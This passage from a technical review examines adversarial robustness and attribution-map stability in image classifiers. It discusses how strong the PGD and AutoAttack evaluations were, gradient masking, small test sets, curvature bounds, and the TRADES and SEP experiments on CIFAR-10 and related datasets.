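Only the last of these concerns stability. Training then blanks out the spurious features and minimizes

$$\ell(x, y) + \alpha\, \ell(x^{\text{adv}}, y) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \Big\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \Big\|^2 ,$$

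where $S$ is the set of spurious features and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is an image that the fast gradient sign attack has perturbed. The middle term is adversarial training and the last is a gradient-size penalty on selected pixels. Both protect labels without any help from attributions.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, the refined network scored 71.41% under PGD and the baseline 44.06%. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 41.96% and 23.06%. But Wang and colleagues give no result for the same network trained with the adversarial loss and without LIME, so the whole gain could come from adversarial training.

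Some of the scores are also odd. Under the fast gradient sign attack at 0.01, the refined network correctly labeled 72.59% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but an average of 87.15% of images that had noise, blur or weather effects added before the attack. Such images are normally harder to classify, and the paper doesn't explain the higher score.

Wang and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the perturbation that an attacker needs. The bound is the classification margin divided by the size of the true class's gradient, with the spurious features removed from that gradient. But training only shrinks the gradient at those features and doesn't make it zero, so an attacker can still use them. With 1,000 such pixels, a gradient of 0.01 at each and a budget of 0.03 per pixel, the attacker can shift the score by $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.3$. The bound leaves out this shift,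 which is enough to erase a margin of 0.2.

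## How strong were the attacks behind these results?

The attacks were strong enough to show that some methods failed, but too weak to confirm the scores of those that succeeded. Chen et al., Singh et al., Ivankay et al. and Boopathy et al. all relied mainly on PGD. Nobody seems to have retested their classifiers with the stronger attacks that became standard after 2020. Several comparisons also used only 136 or 200 test images, or a weak baseline.

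Adversarial accuracy is only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness, because a stronger attack than PGD might fool it on more images. Such an attack could still lower IG-NORM's 81.43%. It isn't needed to show that AAT failed on MNIST, where accuracy was 0.0%, because PGD already found a harmful perturbation for practically every digit.

### How PGD can miss a harmful perturbation

Running PGD requires choosing a step size, a number of steps, a starting point and a loss to maximize. A bad choice of any one makes a network look more robust than it is.

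An attack's steps must together be at least large enough to cover the perturbation budget. Ivankay and colleagues used 40 steps, each apparently 0.03 of the budget, so a pixel could move at most 1.2 times the budget. That is enough to get from the clean value to the edge of the allowed range, but not from one edge to the other, which an attack with a random start may need to do.

Beyond that point, extra steps may add little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes against four robust networks. The loss leveled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not reach a higher loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the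 recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, then resumes from the best image so far. It reached a higher loss than every fixed step size on all four networks.

The starting point of PGD matters when the loss is flat near the clean image. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the loss starts to climb only after one pixel has risen by 0.05. PGD started from the clean image then has a gradient of zero and never moves. A random start between −0.1 and 0.1 lands on the slope one time in four. The probability that at least one start lands there is 58% with three random starts and 94% with ten.

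The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a weakness of its own. With $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla f_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla f_i .$$

With class scores of 10, 4 and 1, the two wrong classes have a combined probability of about 0.0026. The gradient is small, but PGD uses only its sign, so the attack still works. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, the wrong classes' probabilities drop to about $e^{-600}$ or less, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient is then exactly zero and PGD makes no progress, even though the network still predicts the same label for every image.

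Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left it with 79.67% accuracy, while a combination of attacks left 40.22%. Simply dividing the class scores by a constant before running PGD removed much of the discrepancy. They also proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)},$$

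where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is $-6/9$, or −0.67, whether or not the network multiplies its scores by 100. It becomes positive once the label is wrong.

Attacking one wrong class at a time also helps. A version of Auto-PGD that targeted nine wrong classes in turn beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12 points.

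### Gradient masking and why these methods risk it

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though harmful perturbations exist. One cause is scores so large that the gradient vanishes. Boopathy and colleagues checked for two warning signs of masking from work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner: a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker, and a single step works better than many. Neither should happen with a working attack, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and a long search can go at least as far as a short one.

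PGD should normally do better than both an attack without access to the model's gradients and perturbations computed on another network. If either does better than PGD, that is also a sign that the gradients are a poor guide for PGD's search.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarizes it as advising researchers to adapt the attack to the defense, use different kinds of attacks, and verify that each attack has converged. For example, an adapted attack on a network trained to have a flat loss around its images might start far from the clean image and take large first steps.

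These checks matter more for training for stable attribution maps than for most defenses, because its penalties act directly on gradients. A network can lower a penalty on the loss gradient by flattening the loss close to the training images, without moving the point where the predicted label changes. Training also uses its own attack to estimate the worst case, so weights that make this attack fail can lower the objective.

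ART's alignment loss depends only on the gradient's direction, so multiplying all class scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. Only the rest of the objective, mainly the cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident mistakes, keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradient vanishes and PGD fails. IG-NORM probably avoided this problem on MNIST, because its clean loss was about 1 when training stopped. If that is an average per image, the true label typically had a probability of about 0.37, far too low for the gradient to vanish.

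Replacing ReLU with softplus creates a different risk, mainly for the scores that measure map stability. Attacks on gradient-based maps depend on the second derivative of softplus, which is

$$\beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}} .$$

With $\beta = 1$, the second derivative of softplus is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and 0.20 at $z = 1$. With $\beta = 50$, it is 12.5 at $z = 0$ but less than a billionth at $z = 0.5$, so most neurons contribute almost nothing. With $\beta = 0.01$, it never exceeds 0.0025. Ivankay and colleagues varied $\beta$ in attacks on the attribution maps of an ordinary MNIST network and found that the top-k intersection changed considerably. At extreme values of $\beta$, the second derivatives vanished and the attack failed, which makes a fragile map look stable. They set $\beta$ to 1 for their own tests.

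### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the class scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

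An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters even when two attacks have similar success rates, because they often succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers from recent papers. Accuracy fell below the published figure for 48 of them, and by more than ten points for 13. The other classifier scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained with a version of PGD that used far more computation. On MNIST, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the published figure for all nine classifiers. The full AutoAttack lowered eight of those nine by one to seven points and the ninth from 64.25% to zero. MNIST scores from PGD alone, including those of Chen, Ivankay, Boopathy and their colleagues, are therefore probably a few points too high.

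Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard benchmark, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), and RobustBench, a public comparison, uses it to rank defenses. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses saliency to guide adversarial training. It reports AutoAttack results at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and lets the attacker change every pixel, salient or not.

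### What each group checked

The table lists the checks that each group reported. The first nine rows concern attacks on the label.

| Check | Chen and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Ivankay and colleagues | Boopathy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD steps | 100 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 40 on GTSRB and Flower | 40, 100 and 500 | 40 | 1, 10, 100 and 200 |
| Restarts | None reported | None reported | 3 | None reported |
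| Second loss function | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient-free attack | No | Yes, on 1,000 images | No | No |
| Perturbations from other networks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several budgets | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack types absent from training | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack adapted to the defense | No | No | No | No |
| AutoAttack | No | No | No | No |
| Steps in the attack on maps | 50 or 100, worst of three runs | 50 or 100 | 7 | 200 |

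Chen and colleagues could not have used AutoAttack, which appeared a year after their paper. They attacked each attribution map three times and kept the worst result, but they do not report repeating their attacks on the label.

Singh and colleagues ran the most checks, and none of them suggests gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 and then 500 lowered ART's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 37.58% to 37.42% and then 37.18%. SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the class scores of randomly perturbed copies of the image, left accuracy at 44.7%, so it was weaker than PGD, as expected when gradients are not masked. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network left ART with 88.45% accuracy, and those computed on an adversarially trained network left it with 72.72%.

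These checks leave a gap because the PGD runs all used the cross-entropy loss. For one CIFAR-10 defense in Croce and Hein's tests, 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left 71.40% accuracy, close to the 68.7% its developers had published, but the full AutoAttack left only 36.45%. More steps on the same loss, however many, might not have revealed the weakness.

Boopathy and colleagues' results for their own methods show neither of the two warning signs. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, Int's accuracy fell from 62.0% after one attack step to 31.0% after 10 and 27.5% after 100, and it also fell steadily as the budget grew.

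The rows for their ordinary networks look worse. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 6.0% at every budget from 6/255 to 10/255, and the ordinary Restricted ImageNet network scored 3.0% at 6/255, 4.0% at 8/255 and 3.0% at 10/255. A network with no defense should fall to zero at these budgets, as Singh and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network did at 8/255. The most likely explanation is that PGD had no usable gradient on about 12 of the 200 CIFAR-10 images. If so, it may also have failed on some images for the defended networks.

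Ivankay and colleagues report a similarly odd result. Their main ordinary MNIST network kept 12.1% accuracy under PGD, but the seven ordinary networks in their initialization experiment and Chen and colleagues' ordinary network all scored 0.0%. The 12.1% therefore probably reflects a failed attack, so AAT's lower score does not show that training for stable maps made the labels more fragile.

In three groups' experiments, ordinary traffic-sign classifiers kept 14.7%, 19.9% and 21.05% accuracy under attack. Designers make traffic signs easy to tell apart, so some of this robustness may be real. Attacking with a loss that ignores the scale of the classifier's scores, such as DLR, would help show how much.

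Running the attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.5 would have been an easy way to check their strength. At that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same gray, so no classifier can label more than about a tenth of the test images correctly. Any higher score means that the attack is failing. Boopathy and colleagues stopped at a budget of 0.4, where Int2 with an adversarial loss still scored 62.0%.

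### What happened to JARN and CURE

Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers with AutoAttack, but none that Chen, Singh, Ivankay or Boopathy and their colleagues had trained for stable attribution maps. No later AutoAttack test of those models seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from two related defenses. JARN trains gradients to look like images, and CURE penalizes the curvature of the loss. The table gives their percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

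| Defense | Published or PGD figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JARN | 15.5 | 0.26 |
| CURE, first network | 41.4 | 38.50 |
| CURE, second network | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| ART | 37.58 | not tested |

JARN lost almost all of its robustness, while CURE lost about as much as adversarial training did. So penalizing curvature gave real protection, but making gradients resemble images did not, at least as JARN did it.

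This casts doubt on the robustness of ART, which also trains gradients to resemble images. The gradient-free check is weak evidence of robustness. Square Attack left JARN with 71.43% accuracy, far above its accuracy under PGD, so JARN would have passed the same check that ART passed with SPSA.

There are reasons to expect ART to hold up better than JARN in a retest. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy alone cut JARN's accuracy to 2.06%, so the original attack had searched badly. ART's accuracy barely changed when the attack grew more than tenfold, and ART learns to label perturbed images. If it lost about three percentage points, as CURE and adversarial training did, its accuracy would be about 35%. This is a guess based on related methods, and a measured figure would require a retest.

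Even the untested figure of 37.58% was modest for its time. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, trained with additional data, kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The best result has not fallen since, unless a later attack has broken that classifier.

### How much 136 or 200 images can show

IG-SUM-NORM's lead over adversarial training on Flower, 47.06% against 41.91%, comes down to 64 correct images against 57, out of 136.

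If a classifier labels a share $p$ of $n$ test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error is 4.3 points for IG-SUM-NORM and 4.2 for adversarial training. If the two results are treated as independent, the 5.1-point gap between them is smaller than its standard error of 6.0 points. Two standard errors on either side of the gap give a range from a 7-point deficit for IG-SUM-NORM to a 17-point lead.

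Both classifiers saw the same images, which can make the comparison more precise. A sign test then uses only the images that exactly one of them labeled correctly. If IG-SUM-NORM alone was right on 8 and adversarial training alone on 1, equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that lopsided 3.9% of the time. For 9 against 2, the probability is 6.5%. The seven-image lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if there were nine or fewer such images, which is unlikely for separately trained networks that each get more than half the images wrong.

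The next table applies the simpler calculation to five cases where a method for stable maps beat adversarial training at the training budget and two where it lost.

| Comparison | Images correct | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-SUM-NORM over adversarial training, Flower | 64 and 57 of 136 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Sarkar and colleagues over adversarial training, Flower, small network | 70 and 57 of 136 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
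| Sarkar and colleagues over adversarial training, Flower, wide network | 101 and 95 of 136 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Int over adversarial training, CIFAR-10, larger network | 54 and 34 of 200 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Int2 over adversarial training, CIFAR-10, larger network | 58 and 34 of 200 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial training over Int2, MNIST, small network | 178 and 169 of 200 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training over ART, Flower | 95 and 45 of 136 | 36.8 | 6.5 |

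Chance could explain all three Flower wins. The choice of test images is a less likely explanation for the wins of Int and Int2 on CIFAR-10, even though a score from 200 images has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. ART's deficit on Flower is far too large to be due to chance.

Larger test sets reduce sampling error but not the variation between training runs. The ten IG-NORM networks that Chen and colleagues trained on MNIST differed only in the number of integration segments, yet their adversarial accuracies had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Sampling error from the 10,000 test digits would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. Of the four groups, only Ivankay and colleagues averaged their main results over several training runs. Sarkar and colleagues' method trailed adversarial training by 0.9 points on GTSRB and 1.4 points on Fashion-MNIST, and gaps that small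 could easily change sign in another run.

### The baselines

The same baseline, adversarial training, reached 41.91% on Flower in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 69.85% in those of Singh and colleagues, who used a much wider network. IG-SUM-NORM's 47.06% is higher than the first figure but about 23 points below the second. Singh and colleagues copied the IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM scores from the earlier paper, so their table compares small networks with wide ones on Flower and GTSRB, which exaggerates the difference between the training methods.

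On CIFAR-10 the gap was almost as large, with 17.0% for Boopathy and colleagues and 44.07% for Singh and colleagues. Both groups used wide ResNets, but Boopathy and colleagues chose the narrowest version, while Singh and colleagues chose one ten times as wide. With ordinary training and no attack, the narrow network reached 76.5% accuracy and the wide one 95.26%. Int, at 27.0%, beat adversarial training on a network too small to be accurate with or without an attack, and nobody has compared the two methods on the wide network.

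Adversarially trained baselines can also have an unfair advantage, because they are trained on PGD examples and most of these tests used PGD again. *Does simple trump complex?* warns that training on examples from one attack can fit a network too closely to that type of attack. A more varied test might therefore lower the baselines' scores as well, although the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3.0 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST.

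On Restricted ImageNet, the baseline was at an unfair disadvantage. Boopathy and colleagues trained it with a perturbation budget of 0.003 but tested it at up to 10/255, which is 13 times as large. Their training attack also used a step size of 0.1. If the step size is on the same scale as the budget, every step moved each pixel to the edge of its allowed range, so the attack could test only extreme perturbations.

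On Restricted ImageNet, Ivankay and colleagues trained and tested at the same budget, 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Adversarial training scored 68.2%, compared with Int's 57.0% at the smaller budget of 2/255. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Int led on this dataset because the baseline it was compared with was trained at too small a budget.

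## Do models trained for robust predictions get stable attributions?

Models trained for robust predictions usually have more stable attributions. Ivankay and colleagues and Singh and colleagues together made nine comparisons of the integrated gradients (IG) maps of ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and the adversarially trained classifiers had more stable maps in eight. In the ninth, the ordinary classifier's maps were clearly more stable, and on MNIST the result changed with the random weights from which training started. Adversarial training stabilizes maps only indirectly, by flattening the loss around each image so that the gradient changes more slowly. But it penalizes only the sum of the attribution scores, so individual scores can still change as long as the changes cancel out.

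### How adversarial training slows the gradient

A perturbation can raise the loss because the loss slopes upward at the image or because it curves upward nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how slope and curvature combine for a two-class classifier whose loss follows a second-order approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, and $c$ the rise in loss that changes the label. The shortest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the label then satisfies

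$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the clean loss is 0.2 and its gradient has length 0.5. The loss must rise by 0.49 to reach $\ln 2$. With almost no curvature, the attacker must move the image by at least 0.99. With curvature $\nu = 1$, this minimum falls to 0.61. Training against attacks should therefore reduce curvature as well as slope.

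Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian around 100 test images by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart, because ReLU's second derivative is zero. The eigenvalues fell sharply on both datasets.

The flattening also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks, because extra steps gain little when the loss is nearly linear. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that low curvature is a cause of the robustness, not a by-product, because CURE, which penalizes curvature directly, also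 made predicted labels robust. Most of that protection survived AutoAttack.

Low curvature also limits how far a gradient map can change. As an image moves along a path, its gradient changes by the Hessian's effect added up along the way. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a bound. If the Frobenius norm of the class score's Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds $H^*$, then

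$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\|_2 \;\le\; H^* L,$$

where $L$ is the length of the path from $x$ to $x'$. With $H^* = 0.5$ and a path of length 0.2, the gradient can change by at most 0.1.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training networks with a penalty on the Hessian, softplus in place of ReLU, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The Pearson correlation between clean and noisy gradient maps averaged 0.73 for the network with all three changes, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary one. For IG maps, the averages were 0.82 and 0.53. These results support the link between curvature and stability, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attribution attack, and they did not report adversarial accuracy.

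### Why a flat loss may not steady the ranking

Adversarial training flattens the loss, while a user's map normally explains a class score, and these can curve very differently. For two classes, let $m$ be the classification margin and $p$ the probability of the true class. Differentiating the cross-entropy twice gives

$$H_\ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla m\, \nabla m^{\top} - (1-p)\,H_m ,$$

where $H_\ell$ and $H_m$ are the Hessians of the loss and the margin. At $p = 0.99$, the margin's own curvature counts for only 1% of its size in the loss. A confident network can thus have a flat loss and a strongly curved margin.

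The other term in the formula acts only along $\nabla m$, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and the pixel ranking stays the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how closely the loss gradient aligned with the direction of greatest curvature on CIFAR-10. The cosine averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, while two random directions would give about 0.02. So along the direction of greatest curvature, the fine-tuned loss mostly changes the gradient's length, which preserves the pixel ranking.

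Kendall's correlation and top-k intersection ignore the length of the gradient, so a bound on its raw change says little about them. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give a bound for the direction instead. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient of the class score divided by its own length, and let $x$ and $x'$ be nearby images with the same class score. Then

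$$\|n(x) - n(x')\|_2 \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images along which the score stays constant, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface formed by images with that score. This path can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look alike can have very different attribution maps.

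The bend of the surface equals the curvature of the score along it, divided by the length of the gradient. Suppose the gradient has length 2, the curvature is 1, and the image moves by 0.1. The gradient can then turn by about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. If adversarial training makes both the gradient's length and the curvature four times smaller, the raw change in the map shrinks by a factor of four, but the gradient can still turn by 3 degrees. Rankings become safer only if curvature falls by a larger factor than the gradient's length, and adversarial training favors reducing both.

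### Alignment between gradient and image

Adversarially trained networks also have gradient maps that look more like the image. Nielsen and colleagues review several studies that found this, one of which called it an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, set out to explain it. They define the alignment of an image $x$ with the gradient of its class score as

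$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

The link between alignment and distance to the decision boundary in linear classifiers extends to ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants added at each layer. In these networks, multiplying every pixel value by a positive constant multiplies every class score by the same constant, so each score satisfies $f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle$. The margin, a difference between two scores, satisfies the same equation. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary, therefore gives the alignment computed from that gradient.

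Real networks have bias terms. Etmann and colleagues show that the estimated distance $\tilde\rho$ then satisfies

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^{\dagger}(x) + \frac{|\beta^{\dagger}|}{\|g^{\dagger}\|_2},$$

where $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the margin over the nearest rival class, $\alpha^{\dagger}$ is the alignment computed from it, and $\beta^{\dagger}$ is the part of the margin that comes from the biases. Take a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 2, so that the estimated distance is 1.5. If the biases contribute nothing, the alignment must also be 1.5. If they contribute 2 of the 3, it is only 0.5, though the label is just as robust.

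The inequality implies that a network with very robust predictions must have a gradient aligned with the input, unless its biases contribute much of its output. But an aligned gradient does not make a network robust, as ART showed.

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks made robust by penalizing the size of the loss gradient rather than by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. For each of 1,000 images per network, they then searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then leveled off at about the point where the biases, rather than the linear part, began to dominate the margin.

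The results were reversed for individual images. Alignment and estimated distance were closely correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet in any of the networks. Etmann and colleagues put this down to nonlinearity, because a network complex enough for ImageNet behaves less like the linear model the argument starts from. The alignment term made up less than 55% of the bound for their least robust ImageNet networks and almost 85% for the most robust, which suggests that the penalty made the networks more linear. A robust network therefore tends to have better-aligned maps on average, but the robustness of a photograph's label does not reliably indicate how well its map is aligned.

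Alignment also does not guarantee stability. Two gradients can each be 60 degrees from the same image, and so equally aligned with it, but 120 degrees from each other. Whether adversarial training prevents such a large change in practice has to be measured.

### Stability scores after adversarial training

Singh and colleagues attacked the IG maps of 1,000 test images per dataset with a budget of 8/255.

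| Dataset | Top-k, ordinary | Top-k, adversarial training | Kendall, ordinary | Kendall, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.25% | 69.00% | 0.492 | 0.723 |
| SVHN | 60.43% | 39.67% | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| GTSRB | 68.74% | 86.13% | 0.765 | 0.884 |
| Flower | 38.22% | 80.84% | 0.564 | 0.841 |

The adversarially trained networks lost fewer of their most important pixels on three datasets, and on Flower they kept more than twice as many. On SVHN, the top-k intersection fell by a third while Kendall's correlation hardly changed, so the set of highest-ranked pixels became less stable even though the order of the whole map was about as stable as before. Singh and colleagues do not explain the drop. A lack of label robustness cannot be the cause, since adversarial training made the SVHN labels much harder to attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found a sharp fall in the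 curvature of the loss on SVHN, although they used a different network and a short period of fine-tuning. A flatter loss and a less stable set of top pixels can evidently occur on the same dataset.

In Ivankay and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved both measures on all five datasets. The gain in top-k intersection ranged from 9 points on MNIST to 73 points on Restricted ImageNet.

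Most of these scores come from untargeted attacks, which push the map away from its original state in any direction. Singh and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, which tries to make an image's IG map match that of another image. The adversarially trained network kept 31.81% of its top pixels under this attack, compared with 69.00% under the untargeted one, and its Kendall's correlation was 0.36. ART kept 70.64% under the targeted attack, with a correlation of 0.65. Adversarial training may give much less protection against an attacker who wants a particular false explanation than against one who only wants to disrupt the original explanation. Singh and colleagues give no targeted score for an ordinary network, so the gain over ordinary training is unknown.

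### Starting weights and MNIST

Ivankay and colleagues tested seven initializations on MNIST and found that the effect of adversarial training on gradient maps varied with the starting weights. The He and Glorot initializations in the table below are standard methods that set the spread of the starting weights according to each layer's size.

| Starting weights | Top-k, ordinary | Top-k, adversarial training | Kendall, ordinary | Kendall, adversarial training |
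|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Normal, spread 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| He uniform | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| He normal | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Glorot uniform | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Glorot normal | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training raised top-k intersection for five of the seven, once by only 0.01, and lowered Kendall's correlation for five of the seven. With PyTorch's default initialization, the top pixels became more stable and the overall ranking became less stable. With Glorot uniform initialization, the opposite happened.

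Kendall's correlation may be part of the problem, because it counts every pair of the 784 pixels equally. Most MNIST pixels are black background, and if their scores are close to zero, a tiny change can reorder thousands of pairs without a viewer noticing. Chance may also contribute if each row comes from a single training run. The networks trained with AAT varied much less, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.28.

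Stability also depends on the type of attribution map. The class activation maps of Boopathy and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept a much steadier ranking than any of these gradient maps. They contain far fewer entries, so fewer entries are close enough in value to swap ranks.

### A challenge from targeted attacks

In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024, later revised), Tiejin Chen, Wenwang Huang and colleagues dispute that robust predictions and stable attributions go together at all. They used TRADES to train seven small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different weight $\alpha$, from 0 to 10, on the penalty for output differences. The networks' adversarial accuracies ranged from 0% to 34.87%.

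They then attacked the maps. For each pair of images, the attack perturbs a victim image to bring its map close to the map of a target image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| I(x_v + \delta) - I(x_t) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Tiejin Chen and colleagues take a large final loss as a sign of a robust explanation, because it means that the attack failed to copy the target's map. They also recorded the loss at the start, after a small random perturbation.

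Attacking every pair of test images would take far too long, so they computed features of each image with a ResNet-18, sorted the images into ten clusters by these features, and took 15 images from each cluster. This gave 150 images and $150 \times 149 = 22{,}350$ ordered pairs. The clusters grouped images with similar maps only loosely, as the starting loss was only about 11% lower for pairs from the same cluster.

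The last column of the table is calculated from their figures for the starting and final loss, which are in units of $10^{-7}$.

| TRADES weight $\alpha$ | Adversarial accuracy | Starting loss | Final loss | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 40.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 36.0% |
| 1 | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 36.6% |
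| 4 | 33.28% | 18.004 | 11.293 | 37.3% |
| 5 | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 37.3% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 37.8% |

The conclusion depends on which measure one uses. The final loss rose by 87%, so in absolute terms the most robust classifier's explanations were also the hardest to make match another image's. But the starting loss rose by 80%, because the maps of different images were farther apart before the attack. Tiejin Chen and colleagues conclude from the difference between the two losses, which grew from 4.2 to 7.1, that the attack became more successful. However, the attack removed about 40% of the starting loss at one end of the range and 38% at the other, which is almost no change.

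The growing difference is weak evidence that the maps became easier to attack. For gradient maps, the attacker follows the slope $2H\big(I(x) - I(x_t)\big)$, where $H$ is again the Hessian of the class score, so a larger starting distance gives a steeper slope even if the curvature is the same. The final loss has the opposite bias, since it favors any network whose maps start far apart. The share removed corrects for both biases, and on that measure the table supports the skeptical reading. The share fell by four points between ordinary training and the weakest TRADES penalty, then gradually rose again as adversarial accuracy increased by another 11 points.

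Tiejin Chen and colleagues also plotted the loss of the attribution attack as they added increasing random noise to the victim image. The curves were about equally flat for all the networks, whereas adversarial training visibly flattens the classification loss. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness work by different mechanisms. But random noise is a poor test of this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the classification loss curves strongly in only a few of the 3,072 input directions, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to each of those few. If the attribution loss behaves similarly, the plots could look alike for networks that respond very differently to an attack.

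### Changing the maps and keeping the labels

To separate the two kinds of robustness directly, Tiejin Chen and colleagues devised a training method called SEP. It adds a term to adversarial training that measures how much the map changes under random noise $\zeta$:

$$\ell(x^{\text{adv}}, y) + \lambda \,\big\| I(x + \zeta) - I(x) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Training with a positive $\lambda$, here called flat SEP, makes the map steadier under noise, while training with a negative $\lambda$, called sharp SEP, makes it more sensitive. The experiments cover both on five datasets and four architectures, using maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values.

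The table shows five of these experiments. Each cell gives the final loss of the targeted attack (in units of $10^{-7}$), the share of the starting loss that the attack removed, and the adversarial accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | Flat SEP | Sharp SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.9, 59%, 35.1% | 1.3, 64%, 35.3% | 7.6, 60%, 34.9% |
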